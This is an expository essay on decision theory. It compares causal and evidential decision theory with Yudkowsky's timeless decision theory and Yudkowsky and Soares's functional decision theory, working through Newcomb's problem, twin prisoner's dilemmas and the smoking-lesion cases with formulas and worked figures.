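# Timeless and functional decision theory: choosing the output of one's own decision algorithm

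## The two standard theories and the decision process they leave out

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the acts open to it, given what it believes and wants. For about half a century, the main dispute in the field has been between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under CDT, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under EDT, it should choose the act that has the highest expected utility when performing it is treated as evidence. Two newer theories rival both: timeless decision theory (TDT), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010, and functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017. In these theories, an agent chooses the output of its own decision algorithm. That output may occur in more than one place, such as in a copy of the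 agent or in the calculations of someone trying to predict it.

The case for the newer theories rests on something missing from the older ones, and it takes a little machinery to see what.

### Expected utility and the word "if"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. The reasoning is bad because studying makes him more likely to pass. To value an act properly, he has to multiply the probability each outcome would have if he did the act by how good that outcome is (its utility), then add up the results. The sum is the act's expected utility.

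Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write this in a form general enough to cover all the theories in dispute:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here *a* is an act, the *oⱼ* are the possible outcomes, *x* is what the agent has observed so far, and U(oⱼ) is the utility of an outcome. P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) is the probability that outcome *oⱼ* would occur if the agent, having observed *x*, did *a*. A rational agent chooses the act with the largest total.

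Evidential, causal and functional decision theorists can all accept this formula. They disagree about the hooked arrow, which stands for "if the agent did *a*". To use the formula, an agent alters its model of the world to show what would happen if it did *a*, does the same for each other act, and compares the results. Yudkowsky and Soares call each altered model a hypothetical and liken it to notes on scratch paper, because the agent can calculate with it without believing it. The theories differ over which parts of the model should change along with the act.

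### Conditioning and intervening

One way to alter the model is to condition on the act, which means updating one's probabilities as if one had learned that the act was performed. Causal theorists object that an act can be evidence for something it does not cause. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

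Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, separate the two ideas with a graph of three nodes. There is a hidden state *s*, which the agent cannot observe; an act *a*; and a percept *e*, which is what the agent receives as a result. Arrows show the direction of causation. The hidden state influences both the act and the percept, and the act influences the percept. The joint probability therefore splits into one factor per node:

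P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

An intervention sets a variable directly, so only that variable and its effects change. To intervene on the act, written do(a), one deletes the factor P(a | s), which represents the hidden state's influence on the act, and substitutes the chosen value of *a* in the remaining factors.

Everitt and colleagues mention someone whose habit of looking at cat pictures is a sign of bad air in the room. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the air is bad on half of all days, and that she looks at cat pictures on 80% of the bad-air days and 20% of the others. Given that she looks, the probability of bad air is 80%. Under an intervention that makes her look, it is still 50%, because looking at cat pictures doesn't affect the air.

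The two standard theories now differ by a single term. In each case the agent picks the act that maximises the expected value of u(e), the utility of the percept:

- EDT uses P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)
- CDT uses P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

An agent following EDT weights each hidden state by its probability given the act, while an agent following CDT uses its probability without conditioning on the act. When the act carries no information about the hidden state, as in most everyday choices, the two probabilities are equal and the theories agree.

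CDT can also be written without graphs. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper, developing a suggestion of Robert Stalnaker's, used the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do *a*, then *s* would obtain". In 1981 David Lewis used hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's acts. These versions give the same verdicts on the problems below.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem on which the two theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she foresaw that the agent would take only box B, and nothing if she foresaw that the agent would take both. She has been right 99% of the time. She has now left, and the contents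 of the boxes will not change. Should the agent take only box B ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing")?

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let dollars stand for utility. An agent following EDT conditions on each act in turn. Given that she one-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.99:

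0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Given that she two-boxes, it is full with probability 0.01:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for one-boxing at this point, but give the right figure a few pages later.) The calculation assumes that she gives each act a nonzero probability beforehand, since nobody can condition on an event of probability zero.

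An agent following CDT treats his act as an intervention that doesn't change the contents of box B. Let *p* be his probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which equals *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so he can choose without knowing *p*. Philosophers call this dominance, meaning that the lower row of the table has a higher payoff than the upper row in every column.

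The theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability *R* whichever act the agent chooses, one-boxing has the higher evidential value when *R* × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that this holds whenever *R* is above 0.5005. Everitt and colleagues point out that spouses, employers and parents predict other people's choices well enough to create problems with the same structure if the stakes are high.

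All this holds only if the agent has no private information that makes the 99% figure irrelevant to her own case. Neal discusses a published vignette in which the predictor asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If the contestant knows that philosophy students nearly always two-box, she can work out that her box is empty before she decides. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about the box, so she should take both boxes on EDT too.

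Philosophers disagree about Nozick's problem. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one, so nearly half favoured neither. Under TDT and FDT the agent takes one box, as under EDT, but for a different reason.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares open with a case in which an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms with no way to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. There is no predictor. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason the same way, from the same considerations.

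An agent who follows EDT cooperates. Her cooperation is almost conclusive evidence that her twin cooperates too, so she compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection. An agent who follows CDT defects, because her choice cannot affect her twin's and defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating, however likely she thinks her twin is to cooperate. Her twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000.

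These payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with "the twin cooperates" in place of "box B is full". If the twins matched only 99% of the time, EDT's figures would again be $990,000 and $11,000. Lewis made this connection in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He observed that the best way to predict whether someone will take the thousand is to simulate the choice, by putting a replica of the person in a replica of the predicament and watching what it does. A twin is such a replica, even if nobody uses her to make a prediction.

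Defenders of CDT know that mutual cooperation gives both players a better outcome than mutual defection, but they still recommend defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cooperating here "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the twin will cooperate but does not cause the twin to do so.

### What the models leave out

The three-node graph has nodes for the act and the hidden state behind it, but none for the reasoning that takes the agent from its beliefs to its act. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) raise this objection to CDT in particular. CDT needs a graph in which the action is one basic node, whereas an accurate description of a machine would show the action arising from a great many transistors. The simplification is often harmless. But if a computer may overheat, and some of its options take more computation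 than others, its reasoning has effects of its own, and a model that starts at the act can't represent them.

Such models are the norm in AI research. Everitt and colleagues call them dualistic because the agent stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it. That is accurate enough for a chess program. AIXI, the formal ideal of a learning agent, also leaves itself out of its model. But an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about, can encounter what Everitt and colleagues call "echoes" of its own decision making in other agents that run the same code.

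Leaving out the agent's decision process matters when there is a twin or a good predictor, because a copy or model of the agent's reasoning then helps determine the payoffs. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw Newcomb's problem with an extra node for the agent's decision rule. One arrow runs from the rule to the act, and another runs from the rule to the mechanism by which the predictor makes her forecast. Both standard theories can work with this graph. When an agent following EDT conditions on its act, it learns something about its rule, and therefore about the prediction. When an agent following CDT intervenes on its act, it cuts the arrow from rule to act, so the act tells it nothing about the rule or the prediction. Under both theories, the agent compares its options by varying the act rather than the decision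 rule.

The parties disagree about whether that is a fault. A causal theorist can reply that the agent's act does not affect the twin's reasoning, and that a choice should be judged only by its effects. Neal goes further and argues that CDT can handle the extreme case of near-perfect prediction unaided. On Neal's account, such prediction would require the predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the chooser cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Because she may be the simulation, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, under CDT she should take only one box. This argument does not carry over to the twins, because an agent who is unsure which of two identical prisoners she is still has no causal influence on the other one, and under CDT she still defects.

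### The agent as a program

The omission is easier to state once the agent is a piece of software. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. It has access to its own source code, S. It receives an input, X, a string of bits that encodes all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output, Y. To decide is to settle what Y will be. (Dai notes that "run S" is no answer to the question of how to choose, since the question is what S ought to be.)

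The world then becomes a larger program, and S is a part that the larger program calls on, perhaps several times. Soares and Fallenstein use a similar notation, with A() for the agent's algorithm and E() for the environment that contains it. Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who forecasts by running the agent's own code, comes to a few lines:

```
def E():
    prediction = A()
    box_B = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
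    act = A()
    return box_B if act == "one box" else box_B + 1000
```

The program calls A() twice. An agent following CDT evaluates its options by overwriting the result on the line that begins "act" and leaving the earlier line unchanged. So in half of the cases it considers, the same deterministic code returns two different answers for the same input. Causal theorists will say this is correct because the earlier line has already run. An agent following EDT does change its estimate of the earlier line's result, but only because the two results are correlated in its beliefs, as cat pictures are with bad air. Its calculation gives no special role to the fact that the same code produced both results.

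The predictor does not need a copy of the code. Dai considers a different program, S′, that always gives the same output as S on the same input. The code of S′ may look nothing like that of S, but the output of S still determines the output of S′. Both programs compute the same mathematical function. When the program is an agent's decision process, that function is the agent's decision function, which maps beliefs, goals and observations to an act. Kocurek remarks in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that CDT and EDT are decision algorithms in roughly this sense. A predictor who knows that the agent follows CDT can therefore do the CDT calculation herself, arrive at "two boxes", and leave box B empty. Under TDT and FDT, the agent compares its options by varying the output of A() itself, so the prediction and the act change together.

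## Timeless decision theory

An agent that compares its options by varying the output of its own algorithm needs a model in which that output is a variable. Under TDT, the agent adds the output to an ordinary causal graph as a separate node. Yudkowsky outlined the theory in posts on the forum LessWrong in 2009 and set it out at length in the monograph *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). In one of the posts, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he reduces it to a single instruction: choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you carry out, including everywhere else that computation runs or someone simulates it.

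### Uncertainty about an unfinished computation

The construction starts with an example in which a factory on Earth makes two pocket calculators, sets both to multiply 123 by 456, and ships one to Mars and the other to Venus. An engineer has inspected both machines completely but has not done the multiplication herself. If she hears that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she will conclude that the Venus calculator does too.

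She is right, but a standard causal graph implies otherwise. Under the rules of such graphs, if neither of two events causes the other, and an observer knows the state of everything that could have caused both, then learning about one event should tell the observer nothing more about the other. Two sealed envelopes that hold copies of one letter follow this rule, because someone who has read the original learns nothing about the second copy by opening the first. The engineer knows all the physical causes, yet learning about one display still changes what she expects of the other.

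The AI researcher Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, works through a version with probabilities. Mayan engineers and Song Dynasty cartographers, who have never been in contact, build machines that multiply, and both enter 758,439 and 990,452. An observer who has not worked out the product gives probability 0.5 to its third digit being even. In a graph with no link between the machines, that probability stays at 0.5 for the Mayan machine even after the Song machine shows an odd digit, though it should fall almost to zero. Adding a node for a hidden physical connection doesn't help, because once the observer knows the states *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the two machines, the probability of their outputs again splits into independent factors, P(o₁ | s₁) · P(o₂ | s₂).

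Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. The node, which Altair calls a logical node, represents a fact of arithmetic that the person drawing the graph has not yet worked out. In other respects it works like a node for a physical cause. If three slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, we would treat the displays as noisy readings of a single result.

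### Setting the output

An agent's decision is also the result of a computation. The agent may know its own source code in full, and know that the predictor ran a copy of it, and still not know what it will decide, because it has not finished deciding. So its uncertainty about its own act and its uncertainty about the forecast go together, as with the two displays. TDT gives them a common parent:

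```
  beliefs, goals, observations
               |
               v
   output of the computation
       |               |
       v               v
 physical act    predictor's forecast
       |               |
       |               v
       |         contents of box B
       |               |
       +--> payoff <---+
```

To evaluate an option, the agent intervenes on the output node. It deletes the arrow from above, sets the node to that option, and recalculates everything below. It then chooses the act A with the largest value of

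Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe)

where the sum runs over outcomes O, and the boxed arrow means that O follows in the graph once the agent has set the output to A by hand.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, setting the output to "one box" makes it 99% likely that box B is full, for an expected payoff of $990,000. Setting it to "two boxes" has an expected payoff of $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but conditioning on an act can also change the agent's beliefs about the act's causes, whereas setting the output in TDT changes nothing upstream of it.

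The deleted arrow also blocks a bad inference. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines an agent choosing among numbered acts, each worth its own number. The agent has found that act 7 is worth 7 and now considers act 6. It knows that it always picks the best act, so it reasons that if it were to choose act 6, act 6 would have to be worth at least 7, when in fact it is worth 6. A TDT agent cannot reason this way, because within the calculation it cannot infer anything from the output about what produced it.

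Timeless decision theory does not require the agent's choice to affect the past. Yudkowsky distinguishes determining something from changing it. The same computation determines both the prediction and the agent's choice, but the choice does not change an empty box into a full one. Like the number 56,088, the result of the computation has no date.

In the same post, Yudkowsky responds to the objection that the graph simply assumes the answer he wants. He replies that the extra node is needed to represent the story. The forecast correlates with the act, neither causes the other, and the correlation remains even when the agent has inspected its own source code. Some common ancestor must therefore be unobserved, and the result of the computation is the only candidate left. This is a good argument for drawing the node, but it doesn't show that the agent should intervene there. A causal theorist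 could accept the node as a record of the agent's uncertainty and still intervene on the physical act below it. To justify intervening on the node, Yudkowsky needs an argument about choice, which he makes by comparing Newcomb's problem with a medical case.

### Solomon's problem

Causal theorists often say that one-boxing makes the same mistake as giving up a harmless pleasure because it is a symptom of disease. Yudkowsky's example, which he calls Solomon's problem, concerns chewing gum. A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of those who do not. A second study then finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people prone both to abscesses and to chewing gum. Its death rates are:

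| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Does not chew | 99% | 11% |

Gum protects people in both columns, but gum-chewers die more often because most of them have the gene. An agent who treats chewing as evidence about her genes, and has no other evidence about them, will give up gum and lose the protection, while an agent who follows CDT will chew it. The best-known version of the case, the smoking lesion, uses cigarettes instead of gum.

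In the TDT graph, the gene affects which computation a person runs by giving her a taste for gum, which is one of the inputs to her decision. It does not affect what the computation returns given those inputs. The agent first conditions on the inputs she knows. Suppose she notices that she likes gum and concludes that she has the gene with probability 0.9 (an invented figure). When she then sets the output to "chew" or "abstain", this probability stays at 0.9, because the gene is upstream of the output. Her risk of death is 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9% if she chews and 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 11% = 90.2% if she abstains, so she chews.

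Once she knows her taste, her choice gives no further evidence about her genes. Statisticians say that the taste "screens off" the gene. The philosopher Ellery Eells had used the same idea to defend EDT, and concluded that a self-aware agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since knowing her own beliefs and desires would screen off whatever had led the predictor to his forecast. Yudkowsky accepts the screening argument for the gene but not for the predictor, because an agent who knows every input to her decision still does not know the output, on which the predictor's forecast depends.

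This requires an agent who can observe her own goals. Yudkowsky concedes that his formulation of the theory already excludes agents who can't.

### The precommitment test

If one-boxing and giving up gum were the same mistake, an agent should feel the same about being bound in advance to do either. Yudkowsky argues that she would not. His argument can be set out in this way:

1. Before the predictor makes her forecast, an agent following CDT would pay to be bound to take one box.
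2. The same agent would pay nothing to be bound to abstain from gum.
3. If the two problems were alike in every respect that matters to choice, she would want to be bound in both or in neither.
4. So they differ in some respect that matters to choice.

The first premise is true by CDT's standards, because binding herself early causes the predictor to predict that she will take one box. With a 99% accurate predictor, she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to do so, the difference between the expected winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers. Binding herself to abstain from gum would not change her genes, and she would lose the protection that gum provides.

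People have their genes from conception and cannot bind themselves before then, so one might object that the comparison is unfair. Yudkowsky removes this difference in a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters randomly assign each subject one of two sodas. One produces an undetectable desire for chocolate ice cream, the other an undetectable desire for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda later gets $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets an extra $1,000. Of past subjects who ate chocolate ice cream, 90% had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

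A subject following EDT who decides after drinking eats chocolate, which she values at $900,000 against $101,000 for vanilla. But suppose she can bind herself before drinking. Her commitment is then no evidence about a random assignment, so vanilla is worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, and she commits to vanilla. Here there is time to bind oneself before the hidden cause takes effect, and still nobody would pay to be bound to the act that is merely a good sign. (The case fits TDT itself less neatly, since its subjects cannot observe their new desire.)

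Causal theorists have a better reply, which is that binding oneself before the forecast affects the forecast and choosing afterwards does not. CDT is therefore consistent when it advises binding oneself if possible, and taking both boxes if the chance has passed. I think this reply does not refute the conclusion of the numbered argument, since causal theorists are explaining how the problems differ. They deny that the difference still matters once the predictor has left.

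Yudkowsky replies that an agent who has to bind herself in advance is spending resources to make up for a fault in how she chooses. She would do better with a theory that has her take one box without binding herself, whether or not anyone warned her in time.

### Which agents would imitate a TDT agent

He generalizes this, claiming that agents following CDT or EDT would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems if they could. The class consists of what he calls decision-determined problems. In an action-determined problem, the payoffs depend only on what the agent physically does. In a decision-determined problem, they may also depend on what kind of decision the agent makes, for instance because someone has predicted it, but not on how she reaches it. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined. A problem in which a millionaire rewards people for choosing an option because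 it comes first alphabetically is not, since the payoff depends on the method of choosing.

In a decision-determined problem, an agent who plans far enough ahead can consider which decision would bring the best results, including through its effect on any forecast of that decision. An agent following CDT would then arrange in advance to take one box, and an agent following EDT would arrange to chew the gum. An agent following TDT makes both decisions without needing to arrange them in advance.

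Yudkowsky himself points out a limit to the imitation. A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code at 7 a.m. will adopt TDT for dealings with anyone who examines its code after 7, since the rewrite can affect their forecasts. It will keep CDT for forecasts made earlier, because nothing it does at 7 can affect them. In *Ingredients* he calls the result a "crippled and inelegant form of TDT". The claim therefore gives a causal theorist a reason to become a one-boxer for future forecasts, but not to take one box when the forecast has already been made.

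A commenter on that post found a harder case, in which you do better by abandoning TDT. You submit an AI to a prisoner's dilemma against AIs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. They know your AI's source code, but in any match each is equally likely to face your AI or another TDT AI. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. If you submit an AI running CDT, the others reason that cooperating gives them 5 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 2.5, whereas defecting gives them 1. They cooperate, and your AI defects and gets 6, whereas an AI running TDT would have gotten 5.

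Yudkowsky replied by narrowing the class of problems covered by the original theory to those in which other parties respond directly to what the agent decides. In this game, they respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs. This preserves his claim but excludes much of what happens when several agents can read one another's code. He listed the question of who "acts first" in such cases as an open problem.

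### Altair's algorithm

The monograph describes the decision procedure in words and never gives the formal algorithm. Altair's paper comes closer. Altair wrote it as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced it in April 2013. All three theories get the same formula for expected utility and differ only in what the agent first does to the causal graph: nothing under EDT, and cutting the arrows into its act under CDT. Under TDT, it takes these steps:

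1. Find the nodes that are results of computations, and group together those that result from the same one.
2. Give each group a logical node as a parent, representing the result of that computation.
3. Identify the logical node for the agent's own decision process, and treat that node as the decision.
4. Cut the arrows into it, and calculate the expected utility of each setting.

Altair applies this to a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent is unsure how its opponent reasons. The opponent's choice has two possible parents, a node for TDT's output and a node for some other algorithm. Suppose the agent gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating against a defector. If the opponent runs TDT, the agent gains 1 by cooperating, getting 3 instead of 2. If the opponent's choice is independent of the agent's, the agent loses 1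 by cooperating whatever the opponent does, so it defects against an opponent who always cooperates. When it is unsure, the agent cooperates if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to be running TDT. In the twin case, any probability above one in a thousand is enough, because mutual cooperation is worth $999,000 more than mutual defection and defecting alone gains only $1,000.

Altair acknowledges that nobody has an algorithm for deciding where the logical nodes go or what probabilities to attach to them. A copy of the agent's code is an easy case. Yudkowsky's own list of gaps includes computations that are only loosely correlated, and computations that reason about others in the abstract without simulating them, as a human predictor presumably would. In the examples, a person who already understands the story draws the graph, and most of the disputed reasoning happens during that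 step.

### Precursors

Parts of the theory predate Yudkowsky's work. According to Altair, Yudkowsky was inspired by Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", from the 1985 book *Metamagical Themas*. Hofstadter held that players who know each other to be equally rational will reach the same answer to a symmetrical problem, so each need only ask which shared answer is best. Gary Drescher defended similar choices in *Good and Real* (2006). In a reply to Yudkowsky's second post, Drescher called TDT more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own. He also suggested restating it in terms of the physical agent, who can ask what would be true if she acted in a certain way and count as consequences whatever follows from the same computation elsewhere.

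The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defends one-boxing within CDT. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), first presented as a talk in 2003, he adds a node for the agent's decision, meaning the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention. He proposes that this state causes both the act and the prediction. If it does, deciding to take one box is an ordinary cause of the million. Spohn compares this to a variant of the smoking case in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, so a rational person would do well not to have the desire. His account has a timing problem, because in the usual story the agent starts to deliberate only after the predictor has finished. Spohn answers that a rational agent was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, but he admits that this may be the weak part of his account. TDT avoids the problem because the output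 of a computation, unlike a state of mind, need not come before the forecast. The two approaches also give different results. Altair notes that Spohn's 2003 version does not lead to mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### What TDT still conditions on

The last term in Yudkowsky's formula, "rest of the universe", includes what the agent has observed. If an observation depends on the agent's output, the agent recalculates it for each option. For example, a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only because he foresees that she will pay him $100 in the city. Under TDT she pays even once she is safe, because the rescue depended on the output she is now choosing. But a coin toss does not depend on her output, so once she has seen it land tails, she compares her options only by their results after tails. She ignores what the same algorithm would have gained after heads, which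 she would still count under Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT).

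## Functional decision theory

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results. Unlike in TDT, she does not first condition on what she has seen, such as the result of a coin toss, so she still considers situations that her observations rule out. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT as a successor to TDT and a generalization of UDT.

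The longest account of functional decision theory is the 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. A philosophy journal rejected a version of it, and one of the referees, Wolfgang Schwarz, published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Levinstein and Soares published the peer-reviewed account, a revised *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. It is more cautious than the 2017 paper.

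### Subjunctive dependence

Two working calculators that compute 6288 + 1048 will both show 7336, just as the machines on Mars and Venus both show 56,088. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two displays subjunctively depend on the function both calculators compute, meaning that if its output had been different, both displays would have been different. TDT's extra node already represented this relation, but the 2017 paper names it and builds FDT on it.

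Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies the number on a calculator's display, what she writes depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written a different number if the display had shown one. The outputs of two calculators that perform the same calculation are subjunctively dependent even if neither calculator affects the other. The calculators need not even share a history, since humans and aliens might discover arithmetic independently and build machines that agree.

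Mere correlation is not enough. Suppose the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink. Their colours match, but a different choice of colour in Paris would have made no difference to the machine in Tokyo.

FDT treats a predictor differently from a gene. A predictor who works out what an agent will decide has a model of the agent's decision function, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to a twin inside the predictor's mind. The forecast therefore depends on the function's output. The gene in the chewing-gum case does not depend on that output, so an agent who imagines a different output also imagines a different forecast but the same gene.

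Yudkowsky and Soares also explain the contrast using Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "noon" contains two letter types, *n* and *o*, but four letter tokens. An agent's act is a token, a single event at one place and time. The output of her decision function for a given input is a type, which may have tokens in her own behaviour, in her twin's, and in a predictor's notes. An agent following CDT intervenes on the token, while one following FDT intervenes on the type, which changes all the tokens together.

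*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The agent still chooses an act, and she asks what would follow if the procedure she is now using reached a different conclusion. The slogan is not advice to adopt a new algorithm, though it can sound like it.

### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares give CDT and FDT nearly the same form:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

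FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(F⟨P,G,x⟩ = a))

- *P* is the agent's probability distribution. Under FDT it covers the outputs of mathematical functions as well as physical facts. It has a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, for instance, with most of the probability on 7336.
- *G* is a graph of what depends on what. Under CDT its arrows are causal, and under FDT they also run from functions to whatever subjunctively depends on them.
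- *x* is what the agent has observed, and Obs is the variable for her observations.
- *a* is one of the available acts, and argmaxₐ picks the act for which the expression after it is largest.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value.
- do(…) is an intervention on a variable.
- F⟨P,G,x⟩ is the variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of FDT when it runs on *P*, *G* and *x*.

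FDT appears on both sides of its own definition. FDT(P, G, x), on the left, is the act the agent chooses, and F⟨P,G,x⟩, on the right, is a variable that she sets to each act in turn to work out which is best. Her model contains a name for the result of running FDT on that same model, a kind of self-reference that logicians know how to construct. She can use the variable without knowing its value.

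FDT differs from CDT in which node the agent sets and in how she uses her observations. Under CDT, she conditions on what she has seen and sets the node for her physical act. Under FDT, she sets a node for her function's output, and her observations determine which one. The function has a separate output node for each possible observation, so if she sees *y* rather than *x*, she sets the node for what the function returns on seeing *y*.

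An agent can use evidence without conditioning on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weather service forecasts rain on half of all days, and that it rains on 80% of the days with a rain forecast. Carrying an umbrella lowers the agent's utility by 1, and getting wet lowers it by 5. The agent hears a forecast of rain. Under CDT, she conditions on the forecast and compares −1 for taking the umbrella with 0.8 × −5 = −4 for leaving it.

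Under FDT, she chooses her function's output for the input "rain forecast", which determines what she does on half of all days. Taking the umbrella contributes 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 to her expected utility, and leaving it contributes 0.5 × −4 = −2. The other days add the same amount to both totals, because a different node controls what she does on those days. So she takes the umbrella under either theory.

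The two methods rank acts the same way whenever the agent's output for an observation matters only after the agent makes that observation and does not affect whether the agent makes it. A predictor can break both conditions. For example, if she fills transparent boxes based on what she expects the agent to do on seeing them full, the agent's output for full boxes affects whether it sees them full.

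| Theory | What the agent varies | What she does with an observation |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Her act, by conditioning | Conditions on it |
| CDT | Her act, by intervention | Conditions on it |
| TDT | The output of her computation | Conditions on it, unless it depends on that output |
| FDT | Her function's output for that observation | Uses it to select which output to set |

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, then takes the act it assigns to what she has seen. As far as they can tell, this matters only in problems with several agents. For instance, two copies of an agent might see different numbers and win a prize only if they act differently. An agent who chooses a policy can assign a different act to each number, but an agent who chooses one output at a time has to guess what her function returns for the other number.

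Like TDT, FDT requires someone to supply the graph. Judea Pearl, whose do-operator the formulas use, worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has worked out how to infer the non-causal arrows that FDT also needs.

### Newcomb's problem and the twins

In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so only the change of node matters, and her graph has the same shape as the one for TDT. Box B is full with probability 0.99 if she sets her function's output to "one box" and 0.01 if she sets it to "two boxes". The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, as under TDT, so she takes one box. Her answer does not depend on how likely she thought she was to one-box, because she can set a variable to a value whatever that value's prior probability. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as an advantage over EDT, since they hold that an agent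 can't condition on an act she is certain she won't perform. Schwarz objects that probability theorists since Kolmogorov have found ways to condition on events of probability zero.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, arrows run from the function's output to the agent's act and to her twin's. If she sets the output to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. Outcomes in which only one of them defects have probability zero in both hypotheticals, so she cooperates. She does so even if she does not care about her twin, because the calculation counts only her own winnings.

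She would also cooperate under EDT, but under that theory any correlation is enough if she has evidence that it holds for her, even one as accidental as the correlation between two pink calculators.

### An agent who is sure the box is full

An agent who can follow this reasoning will foresee that she will take one box, so she will be about 99% sure that box B is full. This raises the question of why she shouldn't take the extra $1,000 as well.

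If she held the probability at 0.99 for both options, two-boxing would indeed look better:

0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

That beats $990,000. But she is confident that the box is full because she is confident that her function returns "one box". When she evaluates two-boxing, she supposes that it returns "two boxes", which removes her reason to expect a full box, so she recalculates and gets $11,000 again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking what elliptic curves would be like if Fermat's last theorem were false. Anyone who imagines that has to change other parts of mathematics too, however sure they are that the theorem is true.

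Her beliefs and her hypotheticals therefore differ. She believes the box is almost certainly full, but she decides against taking both because, in the hypothetical where she does, it is almost certainly empty. A causal theorist will grant that this is consistent but deny that such a hypothetical should guide her, since her choice cannot change what the actual box holds.

### Which forecasts depend on the function

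None of this applies if the predictor relies on something other than the agent's decision function. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed agent who knows this takes both boxes under FDT, because the forecast would have been the same whatever her function returned.

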